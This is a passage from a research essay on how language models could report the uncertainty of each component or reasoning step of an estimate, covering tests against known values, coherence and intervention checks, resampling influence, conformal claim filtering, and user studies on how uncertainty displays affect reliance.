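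The total still needs its own score. Otherwise, training would not teach the model that errors in two components tend to go together, which makes the total less certain than the separate ranges suggest. The components should keep their own scores too, because their errors can cancel out in the total. To make the feedback more precise, the developer could apply each component's score only to the words that state its range, much as Ma and colleagues separate the solution from the confidence.

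Finding suitable data is probably the hardest part. The training problems need components whose true values the developer can obtain but the model hasn't memorised. Statistics computed from large datasets, like those Renda and colleagues used to test estimates of single quantities, would meet both conditions. They would also let the developer vary which component is obscure. If the obscure component didn't vary, the model could learn that the third number in a list usually needs a wide range, and earn a good reward without assessing its own uncertainty.

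## Checking whether a step report can be trusted

A developer who has trained a model to report which parts of an answer are doubtful still has to check whether those reports are reliable. Good calibration on final answers doesn't show that they are, because errors in the reports on individual parts can cancel out.

### Scoring each component against a known value

The most direct test compares each component of an estimate with its true value. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) supplies such values for realFP, the set of 928 Fermi problems from which Fortuna and Bertalanič drew their problems. Each problem comes with supporting facts and a short program that combines them. For the water a school uses in a week, the program multiplies 7 days, 516 students and 18 litres per student per day to get 65,016 litres. A researcher could ask a model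 for a 90% range for each of these quantities and count how many ranges contain the annotated value.

When the models had to find their own facts, Kalyan and colleagues scored only whether a program ran and how close its result came to the correct answer. One model had to estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. It multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations" and got 100,000. The answer key had 85,090, so the model scored 0.98 out of 1. On another problem, it sensibly divided the volume of a bucket by the volume of a jelly bean, but its estimate for the bucket was 134 times too small and its estimate for the bean about 4 times too large. It answered 10 beans instead of 5,583 and scored 0. Scoring the components would have shown that the first calculation made no sense and that the bucket's volume was the main error in the second.

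The annotated values are usable but imperfect. The annotators drew on the internet and their own experience, and Kalyan and colleagues say the facts are not always accurate. The 7 days in a week are certain, but the 18 litres per student is an estimate, so a good range could miss it. An audit by Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the final answers as possible errors. Each problem also has only one annotated solution, and a model may choose different components. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by giving the model the annotated sub-questions, but then the test doesn't cover how the model chooses components. A companion set of 10,000 synthetic problems takes its values from a database of about 500 objects, but it has only 12 question templates.

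If 90% of the ranges contain the annotated values, they are wide enough on average for quantities of this kind. With 100 independent components, the result could vary from about 84% to 96% by chance alone. The test doesn't show that the model knows which component is doubtful unless its wider ranges also go with larger errors within the same problem. It also doesn't show that the model used these components to reach its total.

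### Proof checkers and execution

Mathematics problems seldom come with ground truth for each step. The MATH competition problems, for example, each have one official solution, but other chains of thought can also be correct. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) therefore has a language model judge each claim against the official solution.

A proof checker could replace the judge where someone can translate the step into formal language. If the checker may assume the earlier steps, it tests only whether the step follows from them. To test whether the step is true, the researcher must let the checker assume only the problem and accepted definitions, such as the full leap-year rule.

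A failed proof doesn't show that a step is false, since the step may just be hard to prove. Suppose a checker proves 70 of 100 steps, refutes 5 and can't settle 25. Of the settled steps, 93% are correct, but the share of all 100 steps that are correct could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. A calibration figure that leaves out the unsettled steps may describe only the easy ones.

Running a single step as code has the same limits. A program that tests only whether 1900 is divisible by 4 will repeat the model's mistake and classify it as a leap year. The leap-year function in Python's standard calendar module will correctly classify it as a common year, because someone else wrote the full rule into it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, suggest compilation as a natural check for generated code. Compiling catches a line that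 uses an undefined variable, but not a line that computes the wrong thing.

### Comparing the total with its parts

A coherence test combines the model's stated ranges for the components and compares the result with its stated range for the total, so it doesn't require knowing the true values. In the estimate of doses given out across a region, the component ranges were factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 3 either way. If the errors are independent, the total's range should be a factor of 3.24. If they are correlated, it could be as narrow as 1.8 or as wide as 4.95. A stated range outside those limits contradicts the component ranges, at least if the errors are lognormal.

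The most thorough test of this kind uses probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked for the probability of an event that depended on a hidden fact. In one item, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden fact is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are:

- 25.8% that the newspaper is careful
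- 11.4% that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful
- 37.4% that it will close if the newspaper is careless

Together, these probabilities imply a total probability of 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, so a model should also give about 31% when asked for the total directly. Potash asked every question in a separate session. Otherwise, a model could calculate the total from the parts it had just stated, and agreement would show only that it can do the arithmetic.

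The table gives the gaps between direct and recombined answers in log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The two gap columns use different averages, so gaps can be compared only within a column. Potash also reworded some questions to distinguish unstable answers from lasting contradictions.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Recombined answer closer to the truth when the gap exceeds 0.5 |
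|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 of 2 cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1 of 4 cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 38% of 16 cases |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 64% of 25 cases |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 50% of 26 cases |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 28% of 32 cases |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers, which averaging several samples would reduce. Most of Gemini's contradictions remain however the question is worded. The gaps varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't remove them.

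Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to distrust. In one item about battery charging, DeepSeek got every part right, and the parts combine to the correct 60.5%. Its direct answer was 67.35% because the model ignored a factor that affected both the choice of charger and the result.

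*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such checks to forecasts of real events. It measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. One check, like Potash's, recombines forecasts over a sub-question. o1-mini failed it in 47% of cases on questions from forecasting sites and 45% on questions from news articles.

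Across forecasters, the size of this contradiction was a poor guide to accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.20 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.11 on the news questions. A different check, which multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of a second given the first, correlated much more strongly (0.92 and 0.71). These results don't conflict with Potash's, because Paleka and colleagues compared a small set of forecasters with one another, whereas Potash compared answers from the same model. Potash's comparison is more relevant to finding a doubtful answer.

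A model can also pass a consistency check by being consistently wrong, for example by recalling 110 clinics instead of 1,100 every time. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy a check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

### Supplying the doubtful value

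An intervention test gives the model the true value of the component it called most doubtful and asks for the total again. In the dose estimate, that component is doses per day, with a best estimate of 12. Suppose the true figure is 24. If the errors are independent, the total should double from 316,800 to 633,600. Its range should narrow to the uncertainty from the other two components:

√(0.095² + 0.405²) = 0.416, and e^0.416 = 1.52

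A model might narrow its range whenever it receives new information, so the test needs controls. If the researcher confirms the model's own figure of 12, the total should stay the same and the range should narrow just as much. If the researcher instead gives the exact number of clinics, which the model was already fairly sure of, the range should barely narrow.

The table shows how a report can be calibrated on average and still fail. Suppose a model makes 100 estimates like this one, each with its three component ranges as wide as the ones here, and 270 of the 300 ranges contain the true value.

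| Test | What the component ranges imply | What the model reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known values | 90% of true values inside the ranges | 90% inside | Pass |
| Coherence | 316,800, within a factor of 1.8 to 4.95 | 316,800, within a factor of 1.3 | Fail |
| Intervention: 24 doses per day | 633,600, within a factor of 1.52 | 330,000, within a factor of 1.3 | Fail |

This model estimates the uncertainty of each component well, but it doesn't use those estimates for the total. If the errors are independent, a range of 1.3 would contain the true total only about 29% of the time. The total also barely changes when the doses per day double, so the model may have produced it some other way, such as by recalling a similar figure. Its component ranges would then be a poor guide to what could change its answer.

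A model can also pass both the coherence test and the intervention test while being badly overconfident. This happens if every range, including the total's, is too narrow by the same factor on the log scale, because all the predicted changes then shrink in proportion. Detecting this overconfidence requires comparing the ranges with known values.

Potash's experiment comes close to an intervention, because Potash told the models the hidden fact and said it came from "a completely reliable check". When the records stated every probability, the models' answers were nearly exact, with an average error of 0.07 log-odds. When the records used words such as "usually", the error was 0.63, though part of that reflects how the models turned words into numbers. Potash chose which fact to supply, so the experiment doesn't test whether models can name the component that matters. A new fact also doesn't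 always reduce doubt. In the textile item, learning that the newspaper is careless moves the probability of closure from 31% to 37%, which is closer to even odds.

### Measuring a step's influence by resampling

For a step in a chain of thought, a researcher can replace the step and see whether the answer changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this sentence by sentence:

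1. Generate 100 rollouts from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something in its place, and 100 from just after it.
2. From the first group, keep only the rollouts whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. The researchers judged this by a numerical measure of similarity between sentences.
3. Compare the final answers in the two groups by KL divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

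Take the clinic problem with boxes of 90. Suppose 80% of rollouts that include "February had 29 days" end at 13 boxes and 20% at 12, while rollouts with a different claim end at 13 only 5% of the time. The influence of the sentence is

0.95 × log(0.95 ÷ 0.20) + 0.05 × log(0.05 ÷ 0.80) = 1.34

With boxes of 100, every rollout ends at 11 and the influence is 0, however doubtful the sentence is.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 solutions by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard problems. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed uncertainty or went back on an earlier idea had more influence than those that recalled facts or calculated. A simpler method, which forces an answer right after each sentence, made the calculations look most important. But a plan may have determined a calculation long before the model writes that calculation down.

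One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the success rate of rollouts rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer did not detect this change, because the model still had to do the conversion.

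These findings suggest that written hesitation can affect the outcome even though it is a poor guide to which step is wrong. But a step's influence doesn't show that the model doubts it, since a model can be certain of a step on which the whole answer depends. A step report should therefore pass separate tests for influence and doubt.

The method can also underestimate influence. If a model writes "29 days" in nearly every rollout, there are few alternatives to compare it with. The similarity filter may also treat "28 days" and "29 days" as the same sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that an idea can reappear after a researcher removes it. If the model writes "1900 is a leap year" again two steps later, removing the first mention will seem to make little difference. The paper proposes a stricter measure that keeps the idea out of the rest of the chain.

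### Removing doubtful claims from a chain

Step scores can also be used to delete the doubtful steps and show only the rest. In the clinic solution, deleting just the leap-year line would leave "62 + 29 = 91" unsupported. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, meaning that every remaining claim must follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the remaining claims before it.

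Their method splits a solution into claims and has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. The less often a claim appears in five other answers to the same question, the higher its risk score. The method then deletes every claim above a risk threshold, along with every claim that depends on a deleted one. If the leap-year line has a risk of 0.6, the other lines have a risk of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5, only "January and March have 62 days" remains.

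To set the threshold, the researchers rank solutions that people have labelled, much as Epstein and colleagues ranked past misses to widen ranges. For each solution, they find the lowest threshold at which an error gets through. With 19 solutions and a permitted failure rate, α, of 10%, the method sets the threshold just below the second-lowest of these values. The guarantee is

P(the remaining claims are coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α

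Like the guarantee for ranges, this guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same source as the labelled ones. It doesn't require accurate risk scores or a correct dependency graph, although poor ones make the method delete more than necessary. The probability is an average over problems, so the failure rate can be well above 10% on hard ones. "Factual" here means accepted by the people or models that supplied the labels.

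On competition problems, about 80% of claims survived filtering when 90% of outputs were error-free. When the researchers gave the surviving claims back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the strictest setting they tried. With a filter that ignored dependencies between claims, it fell only to 26%.

An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the method kept an average of only 17% of claims on a question-answering dataset, and often kept none. They propose aiming instead to keep every true claim with a chosen probability, while tolerating some false ones. Their own method stops the model before its reasoning becomes too risky instead of deleting claims afterwards.

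Better risk scores can also keep more true claims. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report that filtering with hand-designed scores can remove up to 60% of true claims when the permitted failure rate is below 10%. They trained scores to keep true claims, and these retained up to 141% more of them on competition problems, with the same guarantee on the failure rate.

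Filtering like this can make an answer safer to read without showing that the model's confidence in each step is accurate. It may delete true claims, and the 90% probability doesn't apply to each remaining claim individually.

### Splitting and merging steps

All these scores depend on how the reasoning is divided into steps. Suppose a model is 99% sure that 4 divides 1900, 70% sure that 1900 was therefore a leap year, and 99% sure that February then had 29 days, with each figure conditional on the claims before it. If the three claims count as one step, the model's confidence in it is 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.69, and the step is wrong, so its Brier score is 0.47. If they count as three steps, each judged by whether it follows from the ones before, only the second is wrong and the average Brier score is 0.16. The model's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the two easy steps lower the average.

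A logarithmic score is less sensitive to this if the researcher adds up the scores instead of averaging them. The penalty for each right step is −log of its confidence. If all three claims had been right, the total would have been 0.38 whether they formed one step or three, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. For the actual mistake, scoring up to the first error gives 1.21 with three steps and 1.16 with one. The three-step score is slightly higher because it is harder to say which claim is wrong than to say that at least one is.

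Conformal filters differ in how they treat long chains. Wang and colleagues' score adds a fixed penalty for every claim, so a model that spells out its arithmetic may reach the stopping point sooner. In training, Hittesdorf and colleagues take the geometric mean of a claim's chance of survival and those of the claims it depends on, to avoid penalizing long chains. For five claims at 0.9 each, the geometric mean is 0.9, while the product is 0.59.

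Splitting reasoning into sentences can also shift measured influence from one step to another. If a model writes "1900 is divisible by 4" and "so it was a leap year" as separate sentences, the first makes the second almost inevitable, so resampling only the second will rarely produce a different claim. Most of the measured influence may go to the first sentence, even though it is true and the mistake is in the second. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because paragraphs are more likely to mix several steps, but splitting by sentence can still separate a mistake from the words that led to it.

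To compare two models fairly, researchers need to divide both models' reasoning by the same rule, chosen before anyone sees the scores. Even then, one model may write more small steps than the other. Giving each problem equal weight, however many steps it contains, keeps the longest solutions from dominating the result. For sub-questions, Reber and colleagues grouped paraphrases before measuring overlap, so that a model couldn't improve its score by naming one crux in several ways.

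## Whether assistants should show users the uncertainty of each component

Even an assistant with reliable information about its doubts would have to decide how much of it to show. Suppose a health charity wants to supply medicine to every clinic in a region for a year, at a known price of £1 a dose, and asks what this will cost. Using the component ranges from the earlier estimate of total doses, the assistant could answer in any of these ways:

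| Format | What the charity reads |
|---|---|
| Overall range | About £320,000, with a 90% range of £98,000 to £1.03 million |
| Range for every component | The same total and range, plus 110 clinics (100 to 121), 240 days open (160 to 360) and 12 doses a day (4 to 36) |
| Overall range and main doubt | The same total and range, plus a note that most of the uncertainty comes from the doses per day, which could be anywhere from 4 to 36 |

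### Arguments for and against component reports

The charity can see from the overall range that the cost could be three times higher or lower, but not how to narrow that range. The component ranges show that the doses per day are the figure to look up, and a few phone calls to clinics could narrow the total's range considerably.

This works only if the model's ranges are widest where its errors are largest. But in the tests by Theron and by Mavi and colleagues, models' reports about their own steps were mostly little better than chance. If the region really has 1,100 clinics, as in the earlier example, the charity would check the wrong figure. An assistant that names only its main doubt could misdirect the user in the same way.

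A breakdown also lets the charity replace a weak assumption. If it plans to keep the clinics open for 300 days a year, it can recalculate the cost as £396,000. But the components may depend on one another. If the same patients spread their visits over more days, the doses per day will fall and the cost will stay at £320,000. A list of separate ranges doesn't show this dependence, so a user can change one number correctly and still get a wrong total.

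Some errors are also easier to see in the parts than in the total. A doctor from the region would know at once that 110 clinics is far too few, but might find nothing odd about £320,000. Readers without that knowledge may take the breakdown as a sign of careful work. Gani and colleagues note that users often treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of deliberation and competence. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for errors in chains of thought, and higher trust and agreement were associated with finding fewer of them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

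Two of these benefits, replacing an assumption and spotting an error, depend on seeing the component values, not their ranges. The line "110 clinics × 240 days × 12 doses × £1" would be enough for both. Only the advice on what to look up requires the model to compare how uncertain it is about each component.

The ranges can also look more precise than they are. The ends of "100 to 121 clinics" come from dividing and multiplying 110 by 1.1, but a reader could take them for the result of a count. Rounding to "100 to 120" would look more modest but wouldn't make the range more reliable. The ranges also take effort to read, which is a minor objection with three components but a serious one with thirty.

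### A tool that shows every component

QURI, which develops software for probabilistic estimates, has built a tool called Squiggle AI that works this way. A user types a question, and a language model answers it by writing a program in Squiggle, a language in which a variable can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number. The tool runs the program and has the model fix errors until it works. The model can then revise suspicious results and add explanations. The launch version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and typically produced 100 to 200 lines of code, usually within three minutes and for at most $0.35.

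One user asked whether a ten-person nonprofit should pay for the messaging service Slack Pro. The program assumed that a searchable chat history would save users one to four hours a month, and estimated a return of about ten times the cost. Anyone who finds that assumption too generous can change it and run the program again. Ozzie Gooen, the tool's main user at the time, reported that building a model took 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours.

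QURI warns users not to trust the tool's distributions or main assumptions. The model often gives ranges that are far too narrow and leaves out important factors, and different runs on the same question often reach very different results. One program put the social benefit a teenager gets from smoking at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI calls clearly overconfident. QURI advises users to generate two to four versions of each estimate and adjust them heavily. At launch, the tool did not search the web, and QURI had no quantitative measure of the quality of the tool's estimates.

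Omitted factors are a particular problem for component reports, because a factor that isn't in the program has no range. If the charity's estimate leaves out the cost of refrigerated transport, every listed range could be correct and the total could still be far too low. Asking the model to list its main doubts may not reveal the omission, because models predicted their own cruxes poorly.

QURI also found it hard to make complex models understandable. People who write a model already know its assumptions, but someone who receives 200 lines of code after a minute's wait has to work them out. The tool therefore makes component estimates easy to produce, but they are harder to check.

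### Experiments with hedged answers

No published experiment seems to have shown people a separate range for each component of a numerical estimate. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what may be the closest numerical study, by Prabhudesai and colleagues. That study showed participants the overall uncertainty of a system's house price estimates, and they slowed down and thought more analytically. Most other evidence comes from factual questions and long texts.

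Kim and colleagues tested the simplest format, a hedge at the start of an answer. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. All participants could use any other source.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer | Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) |
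|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People were also less inclined to use the system with the first-person hedge, so developers who want users to return have some reason to leave such hedges out.

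The researchers assigned the hedges to questions at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were doubtful, and the gain in accuracy doesn't show that people can use such information. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped. If it had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges might have led people to reject correct answers.

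### Confidence by answer, step and word

Later studies attached uncertainty to parts of an answer. The first of these used highlighting or hedged wording. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in those early studies, only some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on models appropriately.

The closest test of reporting uncertainty by component is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The researchers gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

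| Uncertainty shown for | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer | Said they relied on the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 74.3% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 4.16 |

None of the formats significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

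Showing people an uncertainty figure for each reasoning step reduced how often they checked. They opened a linked source on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the display as a check in itself. This is a serious concern for component reports, whose main purpose is to get people to look things up.

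The checks that people still made may have been better targeted when they saw step-level figures. They searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group that saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference. Even so, these checks didn't lead to more right answers, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right.

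The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing an answer into parts, because the formats differed in other ways. The figures for whole answers and for steps came from the model's own statements, the shading came from token probabilities, and each format had its own visual design. The researchers also didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty figures, because they wanted to match what users would get from current systems. Better figures might have produced better decisions.

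Explanations seem to help more when people can check them by reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction on the RAVEN visual puzzles raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, people agreed with correct answers and recovered from wrong ones most often when they saw a language model's explanations. A cost estimate may resemble the LSAT questions if it uses familiar quantities and the medical questions if it uses specialist ones.

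### A short list of doubts

The evidence is more encouraging for pointing people to a few doubtful places. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 participants aged 18 to 26, using long answers by Qwen3-8B about people, historical events and science. Participants had to prepare each text for a teammate but could check only five points. One text had a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. The other came with a ranked list of doubtful points, with an explanation and a suggested way to check each one.

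The ranked list helped people choose which points to check. They spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on points without errors, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and found the work less mentally demanding. There is less evidence that the list helped them judge the points they checked. Their verdicts were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

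The explanations also had drawbacks. Eight participants found them too long or repetitive, and one said the most important thing was why the system suspected a point. In an earlier round of interviews, people had asked for brief information first and more detail on request. An assistant could present the charity's estimate this way, naming the doses per day first and putting the other ranges behind a link.

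The list also drew attention away from what it left out. One participant said of an unmarked sentence with an error that "there is no way I would verify that sentence", but another spent extra time checking whether the system had missed something. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, also warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The method gives its lowest uncertainty to false claims that the model repeats in every sample, which would include the figure of 110 clinics.

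The study is small, and it compared a package of features with simple labels, so the benefit can't be attributed to the ranking alone. Its performance measures covered the checks people made rather than the errors they missed, so a list could score very well because it led to few wasted checks, yet still miss many errors.

An assistant could avoid some of these problems by asking the user for a doubtful value before showing its own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two candidate answers helped them when the model was right, but when it was wrong, 61% still adopted its suggestion. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. The charity's assistant could ask, "Do you know roughly how many doses a clinic gives out each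 day?" and offer its figure of 12 only if the charity didn't know.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers' published rules call for honesty about uncertainty but mostly don't specify how to express it. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. That standard applies to a doubtful component as much as to a doubtful total, but it doesn't require a range for every component.

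OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its rules, which include "Express uncertainty" and a separate instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The second rule applies more directly to the parts of an estimate. An assistant that followed it would tell the charity that it had assumed 12 doses a day, but not necessarily how sure it was of that number.

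Both rules are guidelines, the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, so a user can ask for a range for every component or for only a single figure. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The announcement mentions no rule about confidence in the parts of an answer.

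### When each format is defensible

An overall range is enough when similar ranges have proved reliable in tests and the user would make the same decision anywhere within the range. If the charity has £1.5 million to spend, it can go ahead whether the cost is £98,000 or £1.03 million. The assistant should still state the values it multiplied, because this takes one line and lets a knowledgeable reader notice that 110 clinics is wrong.

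Giving an overall range and naming the main doubt is probably the best default for someone who has time to check one or two things. If the charity has only £500,000, the doses per day could decide whether the plan is affordable, so it is worth phoning to check that figure. Developers should test whether the component the model names tends to have the largest error, and whether the model picks it more often than a simple rule would, such as always naming the last component, before relying on this format. Wording such as "The doses per day are the main uncertainty I can identify, and I haven't verified the number of clinics" is less likely to make the other figures look safe than "The main uncertainty is the doses per day."

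Showing a range for every component suits people who intend to work with the estimate, such as an analyst who will replace several assumptions and recalculate. The ranges should have passed tests against known values for similar quantities, and a program should calculate the total from them, accounting for any dependence between components. Marking which values the assistant looked up and which it guessed also helps. Untested ranges can still serve as a first draft for an analyst who expects to change them, but an ordinary user would be better off with the assumed values alone.
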